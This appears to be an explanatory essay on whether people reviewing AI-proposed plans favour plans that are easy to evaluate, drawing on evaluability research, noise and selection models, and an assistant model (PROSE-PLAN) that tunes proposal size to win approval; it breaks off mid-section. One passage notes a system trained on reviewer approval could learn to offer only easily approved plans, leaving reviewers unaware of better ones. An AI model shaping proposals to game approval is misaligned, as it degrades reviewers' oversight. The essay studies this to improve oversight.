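# Do people reviewing AI-proposed plans favour the ones that are easiest to evaluate?

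## Why the ability to check a plan can affect which plan is chosen

AI systems now propose plans, such as a change to a program or a series of experiments, and a person approves a plan, rejects it or chooses among several. The decision should depend on how well each plan would turn out, but it can also depend on how easily the person can judge that. If people favour the plans that are easiest to judge, they will pass over some better ones, and the loss will be hard to notice because people seldom carry out plans they have rejected.

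Suppose a company's online shop sometimes charges customers twice. A coding agent, an AI system that writes and edits software largely on its own, proposes two fixes. One is a dozen-line patch that checks for an earlier payment on the same order before taking a new one. An engineer can read it in five minutes. The other is a redesign of the shop's order handling which, if it works, would prevent double charges and several related faults. It touches dozens of files, and the engineer would need days to assess it. The redesign may be the better fix, but it may also contain a mistake that loses a week's orders.

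Each remedy is a *plan*, a sequence of steps proposed to reach a goal and judged before anyone carries it out. The engineer is the *reviewer*, the person who approves, rejects or chooses among the AI's plans (many papers say "overseer" or "evaluator"). A plan's *true value* is how well it would work in practice, which may differ from how good it looks beforehand. Its *evaluability* is how accurately and easily a given reviewer can judge that true value. Evaluability therefore depends on both the plan and the reviewer. The engineer who built the order system might assess the redesign in an afternoon, while a newcomer might not manage it at all. Easier checks can also be less accurate. For example, running the existing tests on the redesign takes little effort but may reveal far less than a month's trial would.

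The question is whether reviewers approve easily evaluated plans more often than hard-to-evaluate plans of equal true value. Suppose they approve 80 per cent of the easily evaluated plans and 60 per cent of the equally good plans that are hard to evaluate. The difference of 20 percentage points is the *selection gap*. The plans compared must be equally good, because a team that approves more patches than redesigns may have received better patches.

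### Three behaviours that are easy to confuse

The engineer may approve the patch because she has checked it and reject the redesign because she cannot check it. She may do so even if she thinks the redesign is probably better. This preference for plans she can check is not necessarily a mistake, since days of an engineer's time cost money, and so does an undetected fault in a payment system.

Now suppose that the agent attaches a clear two-page summary and a diagram to the redesign. The engineer quickly understands the idea and likes it. But the dozens of files are as hard to check as before, and she is no better able to tell whether the summary describes them accurately. She favours the plan because it reads well. People confuse this preference with a preference for checkable plans because a short patch is usually both pleasant to read and quick to verify. An experimenter can separate the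 two by testing whether a change in presentation makes reviewers more accurate or only more favourable.

On a busy day the same engineer might skim the redesign, see that the agent reports no failing tests, and approve it. If the plan turns out to be bad, the engineer has shown *overreliance*, which means accepting an AI's output when it is wrong. Researchers have studied overreliance extensively in experiments, mostly using answers and predictions rather than plans. Overreliance raises the approval rate of hard-to-evaluate plans, so it has the opposite effect on the selection gap from caution. If some engineers on a team reject whatever they cannot check and others approve it unread, their combined record might show no selection gap, even though nobody on the team can tell a good redesign from a bad one.

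### The evaluability hypothesis

The question has its roots in psychological research on shopping. In *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, Hsee (1996) asked 116 students to imagine that they were music majors looking for a second-hand music dictionary, with between $10 and $50 to spend. One dictionary had 10,000 entries and looked like new. The other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. Some students saw both dictionaries and priced each of them (*joint evaluation*). The rest saw and priced only one (*separate evaluation*).

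Students who saw both dictionaries offered more for the larger one, which had a torn cover. Students who saw only one dictionary offered more if it was the smaller, like-new one. The joint preference was highly significant (p < .001), but the evidence for the separate preference was weak (p = .1). The change in preference between the two conditions was also highly significant. Hsee set out to explain this change, called a *preference reversal*.

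His explanation is that some attributes are hard to evaluate independently, meaning that a person does not know, without a comparison, how good a given value is. Few students know whether 10,000 entries is a lot for a music dictionary, but everyone knows that a torn cover is a defect. A student who sees only one dictionary therefore relies on the cover, while a student who sees both can tell that one has twice as many entries, so the number of entries has more influence on their judgement. The evaluability hypothesis is the general claim that hard-to-evaluate attributes have less influence in separate evaluation than in joint evaluation, and easy-to-evaluate attributes have more.

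Hsee had offered this explanation after seeing the dictionary results, so he next predicted a reversal before testing for it. He asked 112 students to set a salary for a programmer who would work in an unfamiliar language named KY. One candidate had written 70 KY programs and had a grade average of 3.0 out of 5, and the other had written 10 programs and had an average of 4.9. Students rated how clear an idea they had of each attribute's worth on a four-point scale, averaging 3.7 for grades and 2.1 for KY experience. *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options* (Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1999) reports that students who saw both candidates set an average salary of $33,200 for the experienced one and $31,200 for the one with high grades. When students saw only one candidate, the average fell to $26,800 for the experienced candidate and rose slightly to $32,700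 for the other.

The best causal evidence comes from an experiment in which Hsee changed how easily people could evaluate an attribute without changing the options. The options were two CD changers, one with less sound distortion and room for 5 discs, the other with more distortion and room for 20. Every student learned that lower distortion meant better sound. Half also read a sentence giving the range, from .002 per cent for the best machines on the market to .012 per cent for the worst. Among students who saw only one machine, those without the range offered $44 more for the 20-disc model, while those given the range offered $45 more for the better-sounding one. With the range, preferences no longer reversed between students who saw one machine and those who saw both.

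Partial clarification can have the opposite effect. In another of Hsee's experiments, 98 students priced television sets using two unexplained ratings, one for picture clarity and one for warranty, and no reversal appeared. He then told them that the warranty rating was a number of months. Students who saw both sets preferred the one with the clearer picture, while those who saw only one tended to offer more for the set with the longer warranty (the reversal was significant, but the separate preference alone was not, at p = .12). If reviewers of plans behave the same way, an agent that makes one aspect of the redesign clear, such as its speed, but leaves the risk to stored orders obscure will change which aspect reviewers judge it by.

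Hsee and colleagues asked 294 students to rate a university applicant's potential from 0 to 10, given her score on an unfamiliar test. Students who knew nothing about the spread of scores gave nearly the same rating to every applicant, from 5.13 for a score of 1,100 to 5.84 for a score of 1,400. Students who knew that these were the worst and best possible scores gave 3.04 and 8.30. Without that information, students rated the strongest applicant about two and a half points lower and the weakest about two points higher. The hypothesis therefore predicts that when reviewers can't judge a plan's main merit, they will see both excellent and terrible plans as middling, underrating the excellent ones and overrating the terrible ones. It does not predict that they will dislike hard-to-judge plans in general.

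### When less looks better

In the dictionary and programmer experiments, each option was better in one respect, so neither preference was plainly an error. Hsee (1998), in *Less Is Better*, removed the trade-off. He asked one group of students what they would pay for 8 ounces of ice cream in a 10-ounce cup, and another group what they would pay for 7 ounces heaped in a 5-ounce cup. He did the same with two dinnerware sets, one with 24 intact pieces and the other with the same 24 plus 7 more intact pieces and 9 broken ones. In both cases, students who saw only the smaller option offered more than those who saw only the larger one. Students who saw both offered more for the larger option.

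| What students priced | Both options shown | One option shown |
|---|---|---|
| Programmer: 70 programs, grades 3.0 | $33,200 | $26,800 |
| Programmer: 10 programs, grades 4.9 | $31,200 | $32,700 |
| CD changer: less distortion, 5 discs (range unknown) | $228 | $212 |
| CD changer: more distortion, 20 discs (range unknown) | $204 | $256 |
| CD changer: less distortion, 5 discs (range known) | $222 | $222 |
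| CD changer: more distortion, 20 discs (range known) | $186 | $177 |
| Ice cream: 8 oz in a 10 oz cup | $1.85 | $1.66 |
| Ice cream: 7 oz in a 5 oz cup | $1.56 | $2.26 |
| Dinnerware: 31 intact pieces, 9 broken | $32.03 | $23.25 |
| Dinnerware: 24 intact pieces | $29.70 | $32.69 |

A buyer should care about the amount of ice cream, but few people know what 8 ounces ought to cost, while anyone can see whether a cup is full. Students judged gifts in a similar way. They thought a friend who gave a $45 scarf, from a shop where scarves cost up to $50, was more generous than one who gave a $55 coat, from a shop where coats cost up to $500 (5.63 against 5.00 on a scale from 0 to 6).

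These studies were small and their participants were American students, so it matters whether the results replicate. Vonasch and colleagues (2023), in *"Less Is Better" in Separate Evaluations Versus "More Is Better" in Joint Evaluations*, repeated the gift, ice cream and dinnerware studies and called the result mostly successful. A conference talk on the replication, SIPS's *Interpreting studies where the main finding replicates but not the control condition* (2025), gives the sizes of the separate-evaluation effects among 403 participants as 0.99 standard deviations for the gifts (0.70 in the original), 0.32 for the ice cream (0.74) and 0.76 for the dinnerware (0.97). Support was weaker for the other half of the finding, that people prefer the larger option when they see both, so there is better evidence that easily judged attributes sway people than that showing options side by side corrects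 this.

There are other reasons to doubt that joint evaluation solves the problem. Hsee thought it was the better guide to the objective quality of options, but that separate evaluation was the better guide to how much people will enjoy what they get, since they usually consume one thing at a time. A plan's true value is closer to objective quality, which is a reason to compare plans. But later work with Jiao Zhang suggested that people who compare options also overestimate how much the differences will matter to them. FORRT's *Distinction Bias*, an entry in an atlas of replications, lists one replication of that work, with mixed results. The legal scholar Sunstein (2018), in *On Preferring A to B, While Also Preferring B to A*, accepts that people give less weight to what they cannot assess in separate evaluation, but leaves open whether either mode is reliable.

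### From attributes to whole plans

Hsee's concept of evaluability applies to a single attribute rather than a whole plan. The students in Hsee's study knew exactly how many entries the dictionary had, but they had no standard for judging that number. A second dictionary or a stated range gave them one without further investigation. An engineer choosing between a patch and a redesign lacks the facts themselves. She does not know whether the redesign will lose orders under heavy traffic, and she cannot find out by comparing it with the patch. She would have to read, test and think for days. None of Hsee's participants had to decide whether an option was worth investigating.

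The two notions overlap because every plan has some attributes that are easy to judge. The engineer can see at a glance that the patch is short and that the redesign changes dozens of files, but will find it much harder to estimate how many future faults the redesign would prevent. If the hypothesis carries over, a reviewer who sees the redesign alone will give its size too much weight and its long-run benefit too little. Hsee also suggested that an attribute may be hard to evaluate when people are uncertain how to judge its values, and that this uncertainty reduces its influence. That brings his idea closer to *evaluation noise*, the random error in a reviewer's estimate of a plan's true value. Applying his idea to plans is still a fairly long extrapolation from consumer goods.

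*Attribute substitution*, which Daniel Kahneman and Shane Frederick proposed in 2002, helps to explain why a reviewer might not notice that ease of checking is affecting their choice. It means answering an easier question in place of a hard one without realising it. When the engineer is asked whether the redesign will make the shop more reliable, they may in effect answer whether it looks tidy.

*Processing fluency* is the ease with which a person takes in information. People are more likely to judge a statement true when it is easier to read, even if only the contrast of the lettering has changed. Fluency therefore mainly helps explain why reviewers might prefer plans that read well, and such a preference is little evidence that they have checked the plan.

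### Why it matters when an AI makes the proposals

People reviewing human proposals also struggle to judge plans they can't easily check, but the problem may grow as AI becomes more capable. When an AI draws on knowledge its reviewer lacks, some of its best plans will probably be hard for the reviewer to judge. A reviewer who insists on checking everything will turn down some of these good plans (*false rejections*). But the same insistence also prevents the approval of bad plans (*false approvals*), so training people out of it would be rash. Making plans easier to assess would reduce both kinds of error.

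Reviewers' choices may also affect which plans are proposed later. If developers reward a system for plans that reviewers approve, and reviewers prefer patches, the system can learn to propose patches instead of redesigns. The engineer would then have no redesign to reject, and her approval record would look normal.

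## Models of how a reviewer treats plans that are hard to evaluate

The engineer who cannot check the redesign might trust her first impression, discount that impression because she knows how little it rests on, or reject the plan because judging it would take days. Economists and computer scientists have modelled each of these responses, mostly with job applicants in mind. The selection gap differs between models, and can favour either easily evaluated plans or hard-to-evaluate ones.

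### Taking a noisy estimate at face value

The simplest model treats a reviewer's judgement as a measurement with a random error:

*estimate = true value + noise*

The noise in the reviewer's estimates averages zero, so she has no prejudice for or against any kind of plan. But the noise has a wider spread for plans that are hard to evaluate.

Suppose, as an invented example, that true value is normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, both for plans that are easy to judge and for plans that are hard to judge. Of each kind, 15.9 per cent are worth more than 1. The noise in the reviewer's estimates has a standard deviation of 0.5 for easy plans and 1.5 for hard ones, and she approves every plan that she estimates at more than 1.

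When the noise is independent of true value, the variance of her estimates is the sum of the two variances, which is 1 + 0.25 = 1.25 for easy plans and 1 + 2.25 = 3.25 for hard plans. The standard deviations are the square roots, 1.118 and 1.803. For easy plans, a bar of 1 is 1 ÷ 1.118 = 0.894 standard deviations above the mean, and 18.6 per cent of a normal distribution is above that point. For hard plans, the bar is 1 ÷ 1.803 = 0.555 standard deviations above the mean, and 29.0 per cent of estimates are above it.

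So this reviewer favours the plans she is worst at judging. Noise spreads her estimates of hard plans in both directions, but at a high bar only the overestimates affect what she approves. At a low bar the underestimates matter more. With a bar of −0.5, she approves 67 per cent of easy plans and 61 per cent of hard ones.

### Discounting an uncertain estimate

A reviewer who knows that her estimates of redesigns are unreliable should not take them at face value. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for combining evidence with prior knowledge, gives the size of the correction. When the average plan is worth 0, a plan's expected true value is its estimate multiplied by the share of the estimates' variance that comes from real differences between plans, which is 1 ÷ 1.25 = 0.8 for easy plans and 1 ÷ 3.25 = 0.308 for hard ones. A plan estimated at 2 is therefore worth 1.6 on average if it is easy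 to evaluate and 0.62 if it is hard. The correction moves estimates of hard plans further towards the average, much as Hsee's students gave middling ratings to applicants whose test scores they could not interpret.

Suppose the reviewer applies this discount and keeps the same bar, approving plans with an expected true value above 1. An easy plan then needs an estimate above 1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25, and a hard plan needs one above 1 ÷ 0.308 = 3.25. These thresholds are 1.118 and 1.803 standard deviations above the mean of her estimates, so she approves 13.2 per cent of easy plans and 3.6 per cent of hard ones.

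With the bar at −0.5, the same rule gives cut-offs of −0.625 for easy plans and −1.625 for hard ones, and she passes 71 per cent of easy plans and 82 per cent of hard ones. After discounting, her estimate of a hard plan is close to the average, so it clears a low bar but not a high one. A rational reviewer will therefore tend to favour easy plans where approval is rare and hard plans where it is routine.

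| How the reviewer decides | Bar | Easy plans approved | Hard plans approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw estimate | 1 | 18.6% | 29.0% |
| Discounted by Bayes' rule | 1 | 13.2% | 3.6% |
| Raw estimate | −0.5 | 67% | 61% |
| Discounted by Bayes' rule | −0.5 | 71% | 82% |

A selection gap alone is therefore not evidence of bias. With the bar at 1, the rational gap in this example is 9.6 percentage points in favour of easy plans, and the bias is whatever the reviewer adds to that. If she passed 13.2 per cent of easy plans and 1 per cent of hard ones, about 2.6 points of her 12.2-point gap would be bias. If she approved equal shares of both, she would be giving hard plans too much credit, even though her record would look even-handed. To separate bias from a rational discount, an experimenter has to know how accurate the reviewer's estimates are.

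In the example, the Bayesian reviewer's discount is rational, but it still leads her to reject more than three-quarters of the good hard plans. 15.9 per cent of hard plans are worth more than 1, and she approves only 3.6 per cent of hard plans in all. Only more accurate judgement would let her approve the rest of the good ones without approving too many bad ones.

The average also hides a good deal. The selection gap compares plans of equal true value, and its size and direction depend on which value that is:

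| True value of the plan (bar at 1) | Raw estimate: easy | Raw estimate: hard | Bayes' rule: easy | Bayes' rule: hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.3% | 25.2% | 0.6% | 1.5% |
| 1 | 50.0% | 50.0% | 30.9% | 6.7% |
| 2 | 97.7% | 74.8% | 93.3% | 20.2% |

The reviewer who trusts raw estimates approves excellent plans less often when they are hard to evaluate, but approves mediocre plans more often. The extra approvals of mediocre plans outnumber the lost approvals of excellent ones, so she favours hard-to-evaluate plans overall. An experiment would show her favouring easy-to-evaluate plans if it used only excellent plans, and the opposite if it used only mediocre ones.

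The rational discount also depends on the reviewer's beliefs about hard plans as a class. If the agent's redesigns were better than its patches on average, with a mean of 0.5 instead of 0, she should pull her estimates of redesigns towards 0.5. At a bar of 1, she would then pass 18.4 per cent of redesigns, compared with 13.2 per cent of patches.

### Statistical discrimination

Economists developed the noise model to explain why employers might treat equally able groups of workers differently. Phelps (1972), in *The statistical theory of racism and sexism*, described an employer who sees only a test score, which reflects a worker's skill plus random error, and predicts the worker's skill by combining the score with the average for the worker's group. Economists call this *statistical discrimination* because it doesn't require hostility from the employer. Aigner and Cain (1977), in *Statistical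 Theories of Discrimination in Labor Markets*, pointed out that Phelps assumed for most of his article that the errors were equally large in both groups. They then asked what happens when the test is less reliable for one group.

Their first answer was that unequal reliability does not by itself lower a group's average pay. If employers pay each worker a wage equal to their expected skill, high scorers in the less reliably tested group earn less than equally high scorers in the other group, low scorers earn more than equally low scorers in the other group, and these differences cancel out.

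The cancelling stops when employers hire only people with high scores. In Aigner and Cain's extreme case, the test measures skill perfectly for one group and not at all for the other, and a minimum wage makes it unprofitable to hire anyone whose expected skill is average or below. Employers then hire half of the first group and nobody from the second, although the two groups are equally skilled. Plan review is closer to this case, because a reviewer usually has to accept a plan or reject it. If the engineer could try the redesign on a small share of the shop's orders, she could adjust that share somewhat as an employer adjusts a wage, and plans that are hard to evaluate should be at less of a disadvantage.

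Aigner and Cain also considered risk-averse employers, who subtract a penalty from the expected skill in proportion to the variance that remains once the score is known. In the example above, the remaining variance is 0.2 for easy plans and 0.69 for hard ones. A reviewer who subtracted exactly those amounts would pass 9.0 per cent of easy plans and 0.1 per cent of hard ones at a bar of 1. At a bar of −0.5, the figures would be 63 per cent for easy plans and 36 per cent for hard ones. Risk aversion can therefore make a reviewer favour easy plans even where a risk-neutral reviewer would favour hard ones.

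They doubted that risk aversion could explain large differences in pay. Big firms can absorb an occasional bad hire, less cautious employers will bid for workers whom others undervalue, and a large pay penalty would give someone a reason to design a better test. The arguments about big firms and better tests also apply to plans, at least where no single plan could ruin the company. The argument about competing employers hardly applies, because no rival reviewer is waiting to take up the redesign that the engineer rejects.

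Their assumption about beliefs is also hard to apply to plan review. They assumed that employers know each group's true average skill, because employers who get it wrong lose out to competitors and because employers can see how well the people they hire perform. A reviewer sees how a redesign turns out only if she approves it. If she wrongly believes that redesigns usually fail and rejects nearly all of them, she will see few results that could correct her.

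### Reviewers who do not know how noisy their estimates are

The Bayesian reviewer has to know how unreliable her estimates are, and many reviewers probably don't. *On Fair Selection in the Presence of Implicit Variance* (Emelianov, Gast and colleagues, 2020) studies selectors who lack this knowledge. In its model, two groups of candidates have the same distribution of quality, and the selector's estimates are right on average for both groups but noisier for one. The paper calls this unnoticed difference in noise *implicit variance*.

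They proved a general version of the result in the worked example. A selector who ranks everyone by raw estimate picks a larger share of the high-noise group than of the low-noise group when taking fewer than half of the candidates, a smaller share when taking more than half, and equal shares at exactly half. For a Bayesian selector, the first two results are reversed. The proofs assume normal distributions and a very large pool of candidates, though simulations gave similar results under other assumptions.

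Emelianov and colleagues also found a partial remedy that doesn't require knowing the noise. When raw ranking would select unequal fractions of each group, selecting the same fraction of each raises the average quality of those selected. An engineering manager could apply this by approving the best tenth of the patches and the best tenth of the redesigns, instead of ranking them on one scale. In the numerical example, equal fractions would put the bar for hard plans 1.6 times as far from the average as the bar for easy plans, while Bayes' rule would put it 2.6 times as far. The quota therefore corrects in the right direction but not far enough, and it would make selection worse for a reviewer who already discounts correctly.

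The models above assume a fixed pool of candidates. In *Fairness in Selection Problems with Strategic Candidates*, Emelianov, Gast and Loiseau (2022) model candidates who can put in effort to improve their quality and their chances of being chosen by a Bayesian selector. When the reward was large and effort was equally hard for both groups, the high-noise candidates worked harder on average and the low-noise group ended up underrepresented, even where the high-noise group would have been underrepresented in a fixed pool. When effort was harder for one group, that difference determined which group was underrepresented, regardless of noise. Predictions that assume a fixed set of plans may therefore fail if whoever proposes the plans responds to what gets approved.

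### What noise does to the plans that are approved

A reviewer who trusts raw estimates will also tend to be disappointed by the plans she chooses. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that when people pick the option with the highest estimated value, its estimate tends to be too high, even if estimates are right on average. An option often ranks first partly because someone overestimated it. If three options are all worth 0 and their estimates have a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate averages 0.85, so the chosen option falls short of its estimate by 0.85 on average.

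The disappointment shrinks when one option really is better than the others, but more slowly than Smith and Winkler first reported. Their *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007) replaced figures that a simulation error had made too small. When the true values are one standard deviation of the noise apart, people choose the best option 73 per cent of the time and the average disappointment is 0.54, not the 0.22 first published. At two standard deviations apart, they choose the best option 92 per cent of the time and the average disappointment is 0.21.

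In the original case every option is equally noisy, so the curse inflates expectations without favouring one kind of option. When the noise is unequal, it also favours the noisier options. In the worked example, the reviewer who approves raw estimates above 1 expects her approved easy plans to be worth 1.61 on average, but they turn out to be worth 1.29. She expects 2.13 from her approved hard plans and gets 0.66, which is below the bar she meant to apply. Smith and Winkler proposed discounting estimates by Bayes' rule, which they described as a kind of disciplined skepticism. After a few redesigns that fell far short of their promise, an engineer might reach something like the right discount without doing any mathematics, though she might also discount too heavily.

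If noise does this much damage, making plans easier to judge should improve the quality of those approved. Lu and Smits (2026), in *Decision Noise in Threshold Selection*, proved a strong version of this for reviewers who approve a fixed share of plans, such as a team with room for ten changes a month. If all the errors in their estimates shrink by the same factor, the share of approved plans that meet any given standard of quality stays the same or rises. The proof does not assume normal distributions or errors that are independent of true value.

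If a reviewer keeps a fixed bar and lets the number of approvals vary, more noise never reduces what Lu and Smits called selection loss, which is the sum, over all mistaken approvals and rejections, of the distance between the plan's true value and the bar. But noise can raise the average value of the approved plans. With normal distributions and independent errors, this happens when a perfect reviewer would approve more than about 80 per cent of plans. In the worked example, a perfect reviewer with a bar at −1 approves 84.1 per cent of plans, with an average value of 0.288. A reviewer with noise of 0.5 approves 81.4 per cent, with an average of 0.294. Most of the good plans she wrongly rejects are only just above the bar, so leaving them out raises the average.

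The improvement is tiny, but it matters to anyone who judges a review process by how well approved plans turn out, because in a team that approves most plans, that measure can improve slightly while the reviewers' judgement gets worse.

### When judging a plan takes effort

So far the reviewer has treated the noise in her estimate as fixed. She could also reduce it by studying the plan, and whether that is worthwhile depends on how much effort it takes. In the worked example, a hard plan with an estimate of 2 has a discounted value of 0.62. With a bar of 1 she would reject it, although there is a 32 per cent chance that it is truly worth more than 1. If she could learn its exact value before deciding, she would gain 0.17 on average, because she would approve the plan whenever its value was above 1. For an easy plan with the same discounted value, the chance is 19 per cent and the average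 gain is 0.05.

Checking the hard plan is therefore worth more than three times as much as checking the easy one. But the engineer needs days to check the redesign, compared with five minutes for the patch. If she values those days at more than 0.17, she should reject the redesign without studying it, even if she knows that some of the plans she rejects this way are excellent.

Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2026), in *Propose to Learn, Learn to Propose*, built the effort of evaluation directly into a model of how people respond to an AI assistant's proposals. One of their motivating cases is much like the engineer's choice between a patch and a redesign. In their model the probability of approval is

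*P(approve) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), where x = κ × (value gain − ρ × g(distance))*

The first part is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability and gives 50 per cent when x is 0. The value gain is how much better the user would find the proposed state than the present one. Distance is how far the proposal departs from the present state, and the function g converts it into an evaluation burden. ρ (rho) sets how heavily that burden counts for a given user, and κ (kappa) sets how decisively the user responds to the balance between gain and burden.

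The formula comes from a theory in which thinking takes effort, so a person starts from a default response and departs from it only as far as the benefit justifies the effort. Mathematically, the default odds of approval are multiplied by e^(κ × value gain). Zhu and colleagues then assumed that the default leans further towards rejection as proposals move further from the present state, and this assumption produces the penalty. They based it on older research suggesting that people favour the status quo more strongly when the proposed change is larger, and that complex tasks increase mental load.

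In the case they used as an illustration, κ is 1, ρ is 0.5, the burden is the square of the distance, and the value gain equals the distance. The last two columns in this table follow from the same formula:

| Distance | Value gain | Penalty | Chance of approval | Gain × chance of approval | Information about ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 62% | 0.62 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 2 | 2.0 | 50% | 1.00 | 4.0 |
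| 3 | 3 | 4.5 | 18% | 0.55 | 12.1 |
| 4 | 4 | 8.0 | 2% | 0.07 | 4.5 |

Each step makes the proposal more valuable, but the penalty grows faster than the value. Zhu and colleagues used the term *acceptance frontier* for the boundary where the two are equal. In this example, it lies at a distance of 2, and beyond it users reject more often than they approve. An assistant maximising its chance of approval would propose a change of distance 1, while one maximising the expected gain from a single proposal would choose distance 2, where the user would refuse half the time.

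In this model, being hard to evaluate never helps a plan, whereas in the noise model it can. If two proposals both offer a gain of 3, one at distance 1 and the other at distance 3, the user approves the nearer one 92 per cent of the time and the farther one 18 per cent, a selection gap of 74 percentage points. The penalty also protects the user. If both proposals would make things worse by 1, the user approves the nearer one 18 per cent of the time and the farther one less than 1 per cent. Whether such a gap is a bias depends on whether ρ matches the effort that checking actually takes, which the formula doesn't establish. It is also impossible to tell from a single rejection whether the user disliked the proposal or found it too much work to judge.

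### Why a likely rejection can be informative

An assistant that knew a user's ρ could choose proposals of the right size, so it has a reason to learn ρ. The last column of the table gives the *Fisher information*, a standard measure of how much one response is expected to reveal about an unknown number. A response reveals little if the change is very small, because nearly any user can evaluate it, or enormous, because nearly every user will reject it. The outcome is most uncertain at the acceptance frontier, but the influence of ρ on the outcome keeps growing with distance. Zhu and colleagues proved that if the burden grows without limit and faster than the value, the information always peaks beyond the frontier, where users are more likely to reject the proposal than accept it. In the example, it peaks at a distance of about 3.

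They then wrote a program, PROSE-PLAN, that uses this. It keeps a probability for every combination of what the user might want and the possible values of ρ and κ, and updates these probabilities after each response. It chooses each proposal by looking two proposals ahead and accounting for the information a yes or no would provide.

Zhu and colleagues tested PROSE-PLAN on simulated users who moved around simple maps. In the main test, a short shared path led to four branches, and each user wanted to reach the end of one of them. The assistant did not know which one and could make five proposals. If the user approved a proposal, they moved to the proposed point. When evaluation took a lot of effort (ρ = 0.30), PROSE-PLAN brought users to their goal in 51.5 per cent of 200 runs. The figure was 21.5 per cent for a program that also learned about each user but planned only one proposal ahead,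 and 20.0 per cent for one that assumed a typical user. Both of these programs kept proposing the ends of branches, six steps away, and users nearly always refused. PROSE-PLAN started with points four steps away. By its fourth proposal the distance was down to about two steps, and users approved that proposal 66 per cent of the time.

The advantage vanished when evaluation took moderate effort (ρ = 0.18), and when evaluation was easy the one-step programs succeeded almost every time. A simpler program also beat PROSE-PLAN on the main test, with 76.5 per cent. It too looked two proposals ahead, but did not account for what the first response would reveal when assessing the second proposal. Zhu and colleagues explained that ordinary proposals on this map already reveal a lot about the user, so planning to learn adds little. The main test is therefore decent evidence that looking ahead and proposing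 smaller steps help when evaluation takes a lot of effort, but it provides no evidence that deliberate probing helps.

They designed a second test for that, with two possible goals, two low-value points that could serve as probes, and only two proposals. PROSE-PLAN always probed first and reached the right goal in 81.5 per cent of runs, compared with 55.5 per cent for the simpler two-step program. The average final value rose only from 4.54 to 4.73 because the wrong goal was worth almost as much as the right one.

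An assistant that was told each user's preferences and parameters succeeded in 99 per cent of runs on the main test, mostly by proposing points three steps away. The difficulty of evaluation did not put the goal out of reach, because the assistant could get there in stages, and each stage on the right branch was itself an improvement. Some redesigns can be split up like this, but a reviewer who approves only small steps will never reach a redesign that is worthless, or even harmful, until the last piece is in place.

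None of these tests involved people, and the simulated users followed the same formula that PROSE-PLAN assumed. The results therefore show what an assistant could gain if people responded this way, not whether they do. Using distance to measure difficulty is also an assumption. Zhu and colleagues expect the right measure to vary by task, and suggest that in code it may depend on how the parts of a program rely on one another. An engineer can check a large change, such as renaming a variable in forty files, in minutes, but a one-line change to the way the shop locks an order during payment could take her a week.

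## How to measure a preference for easily evaluated plans

To learn which of these models describes a real engineer, a researcher needs to know three things about each plan the engineer reviews: how well it would work, how hard it is for her to judge, and what she decides. The researcher can't use the engineer's opinion to measure how well a plan would work, because that opinion contains the errors the researcher wants to study. The researcher also has to measure difficulty separately, because a plan that most people reject may be hard to judge or may just be bad.

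### Finding out how good a plan was

The surest method is to carry out plans regardless of what reviewers think of them. *A Good Plan is Hard to Find* (Balepur, Shu and colleagues, 2025) did this with Planorama, an interface in which people answered maths and trivia questions by following AI-written plans. Users first saw two plans for a question and picked the one they expected to help more. The program then gave them one of the two at random and recorded whether their first answer was right and how long they took. The researchers combined these two measures into a single score. Because users' choices didn't affect which plan they followed, the study measured the value of unpopular plans as well as popular ones. A three-minute limit on each question helped keep the cost of 4,388 executions to about $4,000.

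Larger plans cost far more to test. For *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025), Si, Hashimoto and Yang recruited 43 researchers to each carry out one randomly assigned research idea. Human experts wrote 19 of the ideas and an AI wrote 24. Each project took 103 hours on average. At $20 an hour plus a $600 completion bonus, testing each idea cost about $2,660, before computing costs.

The result of executing a plan also depends on who carries it out. When Balepur and colleagues examined 100 failed attempts to follow unhelpful plans, most had gone wrong at a step that was itself correct. In Si and colleagues' research study, executors made about three changes to each idea, all to the experiments rather than the central method. One idea was dropped because it was too vague to carry out unless the executor invented the details. Such exclusions matter for any study of evaluability, because vague plans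 are among the hardest to judge.

Expert scoring is cheaper, but its errors can ruin the comparison. Si and colleagues had different experts score the same ideas before and after execution. On a scale from 1 to 10, the average effectiveness score for the AI's ideas fell from 6.00 to 4.13, while the average for human ideas barely changed, from 4.83 to 4.78. An experimenter who relied on the earlier scores would have overrated the AI's ideas but not the human ones. If experts similarly overrate redesigns but not patches, a reviewer who rightly rejects weak redesigns will look biased against them.

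A third option is to insert a known fault into a sound plan, such as a step that drops an order when a payment times out. The two versions then have the same subject and nearly the same length, and nobody has to execute either to know which is better. But the original may contain faults that nobody has noticed, and planted faults may be easier to spot than the ones an AI makes. Some flaws also can't be seen in the text. Balepur and colleagues described a plan that looked fine until a user followed it and the search tool led them to an irrelevant page.

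### Finding out how hard it was to judge

Review time is easy to record but hard to interpret. If the engineer reaches a verdict on the redesign in five minutes, she may have found it simple or she may have given up. Her own rating of its difficulty isn't conclusive either, since a clear summary can make a plan feel easier to judge than it is. Agreement between reviewers is useful when they work separately, but they can still agree because the same summary misled them all.

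Accuracy is closest to what evaluability means, but using it to classify plans can make the test circular. If a researcher classifies a plan as hard when reviewers often give the wrong verdict on it, the good plans in the hard group will have a low approval rate by definition, because the wrong verdict on a good plan is a rejection. The researcher would then find a selection gap even if ease of judging had no effect on reviewers.

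A separate panel should measure how hard each plan is to evaluate. Its members could estimate each plan's value, rather than approve or reject it, once after ten minutes and again after a day. The size of their errors would show how accurately people can judge the plan, and the improvement over the day would show how much effort that takes. The researcher should also compare plans of similar quality, because a reviewer can reject a bad plan after finding one glaring fault but has to look everywhere a fault might be to be confident in a good one.

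*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, a study of radiologists, divided 20 patient cases into basic and complex halves by how accurately a control group diagnosed them, not by its expert panel's difficulty ratings. It then compared the control group with groups that had received AI explanations. This method avoids relying on anyone's sense of how hard a case is, but some cases will have landed in the complex half because the control group happened to do badly on them. The other groups would tend to do better on those cases even if the explanations had no effect. Using a panel that took no part in the comparison to sort the cases would remove this problem.

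### Recording the decision

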